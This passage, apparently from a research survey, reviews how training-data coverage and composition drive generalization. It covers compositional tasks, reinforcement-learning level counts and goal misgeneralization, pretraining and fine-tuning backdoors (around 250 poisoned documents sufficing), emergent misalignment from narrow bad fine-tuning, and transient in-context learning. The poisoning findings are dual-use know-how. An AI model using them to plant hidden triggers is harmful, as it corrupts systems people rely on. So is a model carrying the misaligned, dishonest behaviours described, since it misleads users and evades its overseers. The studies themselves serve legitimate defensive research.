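The pairs included in training mattered even when the number of tasks did not change. Across 55 training sets, the robot generally did better on an unseen task if training had included more of its three pairs. The clearest evidence comes from a harder version, in which the robot had to put two objects into different containers without being told where the first one should go. Wang and colleagues always used 12 training tasks but varied how many pairings of first object and second container these included. With more of these pairings, the robot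 succeeded more often on unseen tasks and less often put the first object into the container meant for the second.

After training on only four tasks, with each value in just one of them, the robot succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. Further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised this to 54.7%, but that is a success rate on combinations the robot had seen once, not on unseen ones. The increase suggests that the robot already had the skills but had not learned which instructions call for them.

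All of these tasks are small and simulated. In a test with human demonstrations, success was about 12% on seen tasks and 13% on unseen ones, which is too low to tell much about generalization.

Image generators are also sensitive to which combinations they are trained on. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on four of the eight combinations of two shapes, two colors and two sizes. A model trained on large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one attribute learned to draw all eight. A model trained on a different four, in which the only small figure was a blue triangle, drew small triangles when asked for small circles. If the effects of shape, color and size added up, the second set would also have been enough, because subtraction can isolate the effect of size. Real networks can therefore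 need a more helpful set of combinations than the linear theory requires. Adding one of the missing combinations afterward did not fix the model, whereas the robot improved quickly.

### Where the change looks sharp

Some experiments do report thresholds. On a task that applies two lookups in a row, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) reports a sharp transition from failure to complete success near 20,000 training examples. In its theory, the number of examples needed grows as

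*n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*)

where *n* is the number of distinct symbols and *k* is how many shared contexts the learner needs before it treats two fragments as interchangeable. If *k* is 2, doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as many examples. The sharp transition did not occur on a task with a different structure.

Another apparent threshold involves chains of facts. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) reports that transformers trained on short fragments could hardly connect them into full chains when the fragments were less than 0.3 times as long as the full chain, but clearly could from 0.3 upward. Longer fragments also make the test more similar to the training data, so coverage is not the only thing that changes with fragment length.

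The number of examples of a single combination can also matter. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of images of one combination from 0 to 300. Their model learned to change colors with about ten images of large blue circles, but it learned to change shapes only when the number of large red triangles passed a threshold.

Part of this sharpness comes from strict grading, because Okawa and colleagues multiply the accuracies for shape, color and size. The robot results show a similar effect, because a task counts as a success only if every step succeeds. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the robot's success rate on unseen tasks was 0.8% after training on 4 tasks, 24% after 8 and 82% after 16. If the three steps of a task succeed independently and equally often, the success rate per step rises much more evenly, from 20% to 62% to 94%.

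Training on most combinations does not guarantee success on the rest either. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. The functions were six random lookup tables, and training included 80% of all possible sequences of a given length. Transformers that learned only from final answers scored 0% on the remaining 20%, for every length from two to six. Those that also learned from the intermediate results were nearly perfect on the same split.

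The first kind of transformer appeared to generalize when the functions were operations such as sorting letters or keeping the most frequent one. Different sequences of these operations often have the same effect. For example, sorting the letters first doesn't change which one is most frequent. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, and 70% when all of them did. Pruthi and colleagues also shifted the positions at which each function occurred to make the training and test data increasingly different. Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of transformer, even though none of the test sequences had ever appeared in training.

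## How many training environments does a reinforcement-learning agent need?

For a simple video game, an agent needs roughly 1,000 to 100,000 different training levels before it plays new levels about as well as familiar ones. The improvement is gradual, with no threshold in the number of levels. But an agent that plays well can still have learned the wrong goal if the intended goal and an easier one coincide in every training level. There is something closer to a threshold in the share of training levels where the two goals must differ for the agent to learn the intended one.

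A reinforcement-learning agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and sometimes receives a reward, a number that measures success. Training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely. Unlike the models in the regression and addition experiments, the agent never sees the right answer. To create many environments with little effort, researchers use procedural generation, in which a program builds each level of a game from a random number.

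### Gradual gains in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply of levels. Every agent played for 256 million steps, where a step is one action in the game. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five seeds, for a simple three-layer network and a deeper one.

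| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 8,000 | 89 | 84 | 98 | 97 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

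With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network performed nearly as well on new levels as on training levels, while the simple network still had a gap of 12 points. The more powerful network therefore needed fewer levels, whereas in the regression experiments a larger network sometimes needed more tasks.

These averages reflect partial generalization in individual runs, not a mix of runs that generalized and runs that memorized. With 1,000 training levels, the deeper network solved an average of 85% of new levels, with a standard deviation of 2 points across five seeds. If some runs had solved 67% and the others 98%, the standard deviation would have been about 15 points.

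The same team also tested randomly generated mazes in which the agent sees only the area around it. The agent solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000 and 98% after training on 64,000, with each doubling adding about 4 to 6 percentage points. The gap between performance on training mazes and new mazes closed at about 128,000 training mazes, far more than the number of levels needed in CoinRun, although the mazes look much simpler.

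### Why more levels can improve the training score

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. The researchers trained each agent on between 100 and 100,000 levels for 200 million game steps. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took up to 10,000 levels. The researchers recommend 500 levels for routine tests because generalization begins near that number, but they describe this as a region rather than a sharp boundary.

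In many of the games, once the number of training levels passed a certain point, adding more also improved agents' performance on the training levels. This is odd because a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The effect is clearest in the earlier results for CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins per level.

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
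|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

The training score falls as the number of levels grows to 1,600, because there is more to memorize. Beyond that, the two scores rise almost together. Both teams attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which an agent learns a general skill on the much easier levels and uses it to start earning rewards on the hard ones. Memorizing a sequence of moves for each easy level doesn't help with the hard levels. The curriculum matters more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training, because an agent that never succeeds at a level has little to learn from.

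The curriculum explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't separate it from the effect of limited training. The CoinRun-Platforms agents trained for only 2 billion steps, while an agent with unlimited levels needs about 6 billion to level off, at a score of about 20. More levels may therefore make learning faster without changing how well an agent eventually does on its training levels. With a fixed number of steps, an agent with more levels also plays each one fewer times. The CoinRun agent with unlimited levels played about two million levels. In the same number of plays, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times.

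Training until rewards stop improving avoids part of this problem. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents this way on four games with two to eight players, using 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. The performance gap between training levels and new levels was close to zero at about 1,000 levels in all four games. Much of the improvement came earlier, and going from 1 level to 10 already shrank the gap considerably. The tenfold steps between level counts are too coarse to locate a transition.

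Scores on the training levels tended to fall slightly as the number of levels grew, unlike in Procgen, where they rose. Capture the Flag, a team game, was a partial exception. McKee and colleagues used Elo ratings, as in chess, to compare teams on a level that all of them had trained on. Teams that had trained only on that level were rated 604, while teams that had trained on 100 levels were rated 1,245. By the usual formula, the second group would win about 98% of matches on that level. With 10,000 levels, the rating fell to 1,124. The researchers suggest that a single large map with rare rewards is hard to learn without easier levels, which fits the curriculum explanation.

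### Playing well while pursuing the wrong goal

In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that heads for the end gets every reward that an agent looking for the coin would get. Training on more levels of this kind can't separate the two goals.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 game levels with the coin at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but does not pursue the intended goal. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

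Counting how often an agent gets the coin can be misleading, because the coin often lies in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was moved elsewhere. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random did only 3.63 percentage points worse. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding lava and monsters.

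Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Randomizing it in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. They tested no share between 0% and 2%, so the improvement within that range could be a jump or a steep but gradual rise.

Where the reward is placed matters, as well as how often it moves. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. This resembles the regression experiment in which training on a wide enough cap was enough to generalize to the whole sphere. In mazes, by contrast, when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese somewhere in a region around the upper right corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, although its performance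 with cheese elsewhere improved as the region grew.

### How rare can the informative levels be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) filled in the missing range by varying, from 0.001% to 10%, the share of levels that separate the two goals in three maze games.

| Game | Intended goal | Easier goal | Share needed with ordinary training |
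|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

They also give a reason to expect a threshold. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that a share *α* of the training levels separates the goals. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal still gets the best possible reward on all the other levels, so its average reward is at most *α* below the maximum. If training only gets within *ε* of the maximum, it can settle on the wrong goal whenever

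*α* ≤ *ε*

With *α* at 1%, pursuing the wrong goal lowers average reward by at most 0.01, and imperfect training may not correct so small a loss. The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible. It also can't be used to predict the threshold from the data alone, because *ε* depends on the training method. Training substantially longer made agents slightly more robust in the game with the dish.

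Changing the training method moved the threshold much further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that select levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods give it more practice on those levels. The best of them prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games even when informative levels made up only 0.001% of the available levels. That version relied on knowing the best possible reward exactly, which is rarely possible outside simple games. With a more realistic estimate, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

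Even with ordinary training, the change may not be sharp. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, agents trained with a higher share of informative levels reached it in more of its possible positions. An agent can therefore pursue the intended goal when the cheese is in some parts of the maze and the easier goal when it is elsewhere.

Changes during training can be more abrupt. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent in a small grid where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret dropped quickly at each change. If training had stopped in the second stage,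 the agent would have seemed to need more varied data, although longer training was enough.

### Language models trained in many environments

For language models, an environment is often a program that generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such environments, including ones for sorting, Sudoku and integration. They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments under identical conditions, then tested them on 50 environments not used in training. Every model did better when trained on more environments. Since a single environment can generate unlimited problems, the benefit came from variety rather than the amount of data. But they did not try any number of environments between 16 and 256, so they could have missed a steep rise in that range.

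Training an agent in only one environment helps it little in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two models separately in each of five environments, including web shopping and household tasks. Success in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, while the average change across the other four ranged from −3 to +7 points. After training in a grid world, one model's success rate at web shopping fell from 29% to 10%. But skills transferred well within a single environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's success on hard ones from 17% to 78%.

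Two other comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of variety.

- *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments and reports diminishing returns, because the last step brought a smaller gain. But that step added only 10 environments, while the one before it added 25, so a smaller gain is what one would expect even if every environment helped equally.
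- *Forge* (2026) reports an average score of 53.6 on unfamiliar benchmarks after training on 10 kinds of optimization problem, compared with 53.0 after training on 3. The difference is small, although the model with 10 kinds had 3.3 times less data for each.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the level counts for video games. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "environment scaling" for collecting more experience in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with new rules. Ten thousand CoinRun levels share one set of rules, whereas tasks such as sorting and Sudoku have little in common. An agent might need thousands of levels to master one game, and training on many games before it can play a new one.

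### Agents that keep learning

The closest counterpart to the regression experiments is in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent adapts to a new task from its recent experience without changing its weights. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that training on very broad sets of tasks can produce this ability. That finding doesn't establish how many tasks are needed, or whether the ability appears suddenly as tasks are added.

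Seth and colleagues trained agents on one set of tasks and then moved them to a new set, with their weights still changing. The agents combine objects in a grid world to produce a goal object, and the researchers can separately vary the maps, the objects and the structure of the recipes. The more varied the first set of tasks was, the less the agents' success rate dropped at the switch. In a second game, where the agent pushes objects around, the drop was about 95 percentage points after training on one recipe and about 50 after training on 1,000.

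When agents learned ten task sets in sequence, a little variety in the tasks helped them learn each new set, but with a lot of variety, their success rate on new sets plateaued at a lower level. The agents given a lot of variety still kept improving on old tasks they no longer practiced. The pattern held across different network sizes and learning methods, so a number of tasks that is good for immediate performance on new tasks may be too high for an agent that has to keep learning.

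## Does implanting a behavior depend on the number of examples or on their share of the data?

For a simple backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger, the number of examples matters far more than their share. In the largest experiment on such backdoors, 250 altered documents were enough to implant the behavior in every model, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In some cases, adding clean data strengthens a backdoor. The share matters more when the behavior has no trigger, because clean examples then counteract it, and when a model with limited capacity has to store many separate facts.

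### What the two hypotheses predict

Suppose 250 altered documents are just enough to implant a behavior, and the amount of clean text then grows twentyfold. If implanting the behavior depends on the number of altered documents, 250 are still enough, but if it depends on their share of the data, 5,000 are now needed. The required number could also fall in between. For example, if it grew with the square root of the dataset's size, it would be about 1,100.

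Larger training corpora are harder to tamper with if implanting a behavior takes a fixed share of the data, but easier if it takes a fixed number of examples, because a larger corpus draws on more sources while the required number stays the same. Many experiments can't separate the effects of number and share because they keep the dataset size fixed, so doubling the number of altered examples also doubles their share.

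### 250 documents at every size

The main evidence that implanting a behavior depends on the number of examples comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random positions, and they trained each combination of model size, data amount and number of altered documents with three random seeds.

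The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the largest model had required the same share as the smallest, it would have needed about 5,400 documents.

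This rules out a fixed share, but not slow growth in the required number of documents. The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the required number could differ by up to a factor of 2.5 between the smallest and largest models. If it grew with the fourth root of the dataset size, it would increase by a factor of only 2.2.

Model size and clean data also grew together in these runs. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset the dilution from the added clean data. The runs with half and double the data varied the amount of data alone, but only over a fourfold range.

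Fine-tuning, in which a finished model trains further on a smaller dataset, allowed a cleaner test. Souly and colleagues used a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This hardly affected how many altered examples it took to implant the backdoor. GPT-3.5-turbo reached a success rate of 80% with 50 to 90 altered examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. For Llama, they fitted the formula

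success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

where *k* is the number of altered examples and *n* is the size of the dataset. Raising *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about three examples to the *k* needed for a given success rate. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

### Examples or training steps?

The required number of altered examples still depends on how they are spread across batches. When Souly and colleagues continued training a model with 6.9 billion weights, the model needed more altered examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on altered data. Ten altered examples produce one update if they are all in one batch, and ten if they are in separate batches. When altered examples are very rare, almost every one falls in a different batch, so the number of examples is nearly the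 same as the number of updates.

A higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, lowered the number of altered examples GPT-3.5-turbo needed from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. When all the altered examples came at the end of fine-tuning, Llama needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000.

Training on clean data after the altered examples weakens a backdoor. Further pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly, while fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples that directly taught the opposite behavior cut the success rate to below 30%. Clean data mixed in with the altered examples have much less effect, perhaps because the altered examples keep appearing until training ends. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a model at the end of pretraining. Souly and colleagues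 did not show that such a backdoor survives the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and it mostly disappeared in their small test.

An earlier fine-tuning study, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), reports that larger models need a larger share of altered examples. Reliable success required altering 3% of the examples for a model with 7 billion weights, 5% for one with 13 billion and 10% for one with 30 billion. But all three models trained on the same dataset, so the larger models could equally have needed a larger number of altered examples, whatever their share. The results are also noisy. The largest model's success rate was 97% at a share of 3%, 50% at 5% and 100% at 10%. At 1%, contrary to the reported trend, the smallest model had the lowest success rate of the three.

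### Facts that need a minimum share

The evidence that the share matters is much stronger when a model has to learn many facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and they tested whether models could complete sentences with these details.

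A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training data. Its accuracy rose steadily once the share passed 30%. For a model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at 30% but reached 80% when the share was 40%. The transition also appeared in the loss, so strict grading does not explain it.

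Repetition did not make up for a low share. At a 20% share, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. At shares above 40%, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew linearly with 1/share, roughly as expected if accuracy depended on the number of exposures. Below 40%, the number of steps grew much faster. Even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted less than half the training time needed at 25%.

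Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. If a model can store only so much information, it lowers its average loss most by storing whatever helps most per bit. A bit about a fact helps in proportion to the fact's frequency *f* in the training data. A further bit about web text helps less the more the model has already stored. If the loss on web text falls as *A*/*M*^*α*, where *M* is the model's capacity and *A* and *α* are constants, then when facts are a small part of the mixture, a fact is worth storing only if

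*f* > *αA* / *M*^(*α*+1)

Suppose a fact comes up in one of every million predictions, so that each bit stored about it lowers the average loss by one millionth of a bit. If storing another bit about web text would lower the loss by three millionths, a model with limited capacity should ignore the fact, however long it trains. It should store the fact if the fact becomes four times as frequent. A large enough model should also store it, even at the original frequency, because another bit about web text would then lower the loss by less than a bit about the fact would.

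The biographies were equally frequent, so they all became worth storing at about the same point. Gu and colleagues expect a less visible transition in varied data such as Wikipedia, where each piece of knowledge may have its own threshold.

They tested the formula with biographies of different frequencies. The loss on web text gave an *α* of 0.283, so the threshold frequency should fall as *M*^(−1.283). The measured exponent was −1.152, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare, compared with a predicted 19.

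Discarding some facts can therefore increase the number a model learns. The model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing when its training data included all 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept 56% of them, each remaining biography appeared more often, and accuracy over the full set rose to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was nearly zero.

The capacity argument also suggests that the 250 documents could reflect a threshold share that shrinks as models grow. The threshold frequency falls slightly faster than 1/*M*. If the training data grow in proportion to model size, as they did in the main pretraining runs, the required number of examples is proportional to *M*^(−0.283). That number would fall by a little more than half between 600 million and 13 billion weights, which can look much like a constant count.

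The fine-tuning results are evidence against this interpretation for backdoors, because the number of examples needed hardly changed when the model stayed the same and the clean data grew a hundredfold. Capacity is also less likely to matter for a backdoor, because the model can lower the loss on every altered document by storing one small rule, whereas 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts.

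### Behavior without a trigger

A trigger also keeps clean examples from contradicting the behavior. If no clean example contains the trigger, every training example with it shows the behavior. The loss is then lowest when the model always shows the behavior after the trigger, however many clean examples there are.

Without a trigger, altered and clean examples can give different answers to the same kind of prompt. With *k* altered and *m* clean examples of that kind, the loss is lowest if the model gives the altered answer with probability

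*k*/(*k* + *m*)

With 250 altered and 4,750 clean examples, the altered share is 5%. If the number of clean examples grows twentyfold while the altered examples stay at 250, the altered share drops to 0.26%.

The effect of untriggered data does seem gradual. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred the option that the altered text favored. For a model with 65 million weights, the rate rose from 55.3% without altered text to 58.3%, 64.8% and 73.9% when altered text made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens. The effect was roughly the same for larger models, up to 1.3 billion weights. But after instruction training, the larger models retained less than 15% of the effect, while the smallest retained about 40%.

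General damage from corrupted text is gradual too. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with a share *ε* of corrupted tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase followed a power law, *Cε*^*a*, without a threshold. In a simple theory, *a* would be 2, because corruption shifts the weights in proportion to *ε*, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples in the data cause this difference from the simple theory.

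Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as insecure code or harmful advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on up to 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The full set led to harmful answers about 45% of the time. About 295 examples had roughly the same effect, but about 59 were not enough to cause substantial misalignment.

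Training on 5% of the data led to misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples were selected. With examples repeated to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1% had hardly any. So neither the number of examples nor their share of the data is enough to predict the result.

Those experiments used only bad advice, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong (1,500 examples) or 75% of the code was insecure (4,500 examples). At 5%, or 300 examples, the misalignment score was still zero, though an internal feature linked to toxic characters had become more active.

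So about 300 bad examples were enough by themselves but not when mixed with 5,700 good ones. This suggests that the share matters for untriggered misalignment, but the two studies used different models, topics and graders. Model size may also matter. Across 13 models fine-tuned on insecure code, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found more misalignment in larger ones, though this trend came mainly from models with over 200 billion weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found in another mixture experiment that a share of only 1% to 5% bad examples was enough to make models substantially more dishonest.

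Mixing in good data can also confine misalignment to certain prompts instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When told to answer in a format resembling code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The code-like format works somewhat like a trigger, and the share of insecure code makes little difference to the average rate between 20% and 90%. On some individual questions, however, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share or peaked at an intermediate one.

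### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can even make a backdoor work. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), an image classifier trained on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labeled 7, along with normal, correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When tested on pictures of those last four digits with the patch added, it classified only 9.8% of them as 7.

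Adding 9,000 normal pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, with the number of training steps unchanged. Adding the same number of pictures of the other four digits lowered it to 6.2%. Without normal pictures of 0 to 4, the network can predict the label 7 from either the digit or the patch, and adding those pictures rules out the digit.

The effect was stronger in Qwen3-8B, a language model trained to answer in German when the user gave a certain name. With 5,000 altered examples alone, it never answered the name in German, even after as many training steps as in the largest mixture. Adding 100,000 clean examples raised the rate to 72%. When the total was fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of them altered and was 0% with all or none altered. The clean examples had to resemble the altered ones, since general instruction data had no such effect.

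A smaller increase occurred with misalignment. A model trained only on examples of cheating on tasks under a particular instruction gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. Replacing 80% of the examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%. Testing a suspicious dataset on its own can therefore miss an effect that appears when the dataset is part of a larger one.

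Clarke and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple regression model. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*<sub>c</sub>))

where *n*ₚ and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of altered and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger. The table uses their illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, with *q* = 1.

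| Altered examples | Clean examples | Altered share | Strength *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.03 |

Altering 4.8% of the examples produces a strong backdoor when the dataset is large and almost none when it is small. The number of altered examples limits how strong the backdoor can get, and clean examples similar to the altered ones bring it closer to that limit. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 altered examples even with 100,000 clean ones.

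The formula predicts that altered examples alone never work, but about 50,000 of them were enough for Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model. The formula also leaves out the effect of batches. When altered examples were so rare that the average batch contained fewer than one, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. In the pretraining runs with 250 altered documents, nearly every batch contained none, but the backdoor formed. No experiment has yet explained this difference.

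## How do data transitions relate to those over training time and model size?

Many data thresholds and many changes during training are the same boundary, crossed in different directions. A map can show this, with training steps running from left to right and the number of training tasks from bottom to top. Each row follows one network through training, and each column compares separate networks stopped at the same step. A simplified map for the regression and Markov chain experiments looks like this.

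| Training tasks | Early | Later | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Rough guesses | Generalizing | Generalizing |
| Medium | Rough guesses | Generalizing | Memorizing |
| Few | Rough guesses | Memorizing | Memorizing |

With a medium number of tasks, the network learns a general method and later switches to memorizing, which is called transient generalization. Reading up a column gives the data threshold, which lies between "few" and "medium" in the "later" column and between "medium" and "many" in the "much later" column. Memorizing takes over later when there are more tasks, so the measured threshold can rise just because training lasted longer.

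### A general method that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated Chan and colleagues' experiment on handwritten characters for up to 50 million training steps instead of 500,000. Every training sequence was bursty, so the model could predict the label either by copying it or by remembering it. In-context learning was still improving at 500,000 steps, but it later peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling.

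How long in-context learning lasted depended on the data. With 12,800 characters instead of 1,600, it reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. The larger number of images doesn't fully explain this, because 12,800 characters with 20 images each also did better than 1,600 characters with 160 each, which is the same total. A moderately skewed distribution, with a Zipf exponent of 1, greatly delayed the peak and made the decline slow. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared.

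These changes only postponed the loss of in-context learning. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, at least during the runs, and memory for the labels faded instead. This suggests that copying a label takes smaller weights than remembering it. Without the penalty, remembering may replace copying because attention never falls entirely on the matching images, which leaves a small training loss that remembering can remove. The 2025 follow-up by Singh and colleagues fits this conjecture, since in-context learning persisted when the prompt contained exactly the same drawing as the question.

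### Why the boundary slants

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) mapped the boundary for transformers trained on 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains decreased only slightly as the number of training chains increased, until it dropped abruptly at 64 chains. With 128 training chains, this error fell sharply after about 600 steps and then rose slowly.

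To explain the rise, Park and colleagues described each network's predictions as a weighted mixture of the four memorizing and generalizing strategies that Gibson and colleagues later traced to circuits. They fitted the weights using only training chains, and the mixture correctly predicted how the error on new chains would change. Memorizing gradually gained weight because it predicts the training chains better. In one run, the error on training chains changed smoothly even as a different strategy became dominant, so the training loss alone would not have revealed the switch.

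The boundary also moved when memorizing became easier. With two symbols instead of ten, a chain has 2 free probabilities instead of 90, and the pair-generalizing strategy almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains.

Carroll and colleagues explain why more tasks delay the switch. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics in which the simpler of two solutions is preferred at first and the more accurate one later. The preference changes when the number of training samples *n* satisfies

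*n* / ln *n* = Δ*λ* / Δ*ℓ*

Here Δ*ℓ* is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is, and Δ*λ* is how much more complex it is. Complexity is roughly the number of weights a solution effectively uses. Adding tasks increases Δ*λ* and reduces Δ*ℓ*, and both changes delay the switch. With invented values of Δ*λ* = 100 and Δ*ℓ* = 0.1, the switch comes at about 9,100 samples. Doubling Δ*λ* and halving Δ*ℓ* delays it to about 42,600.

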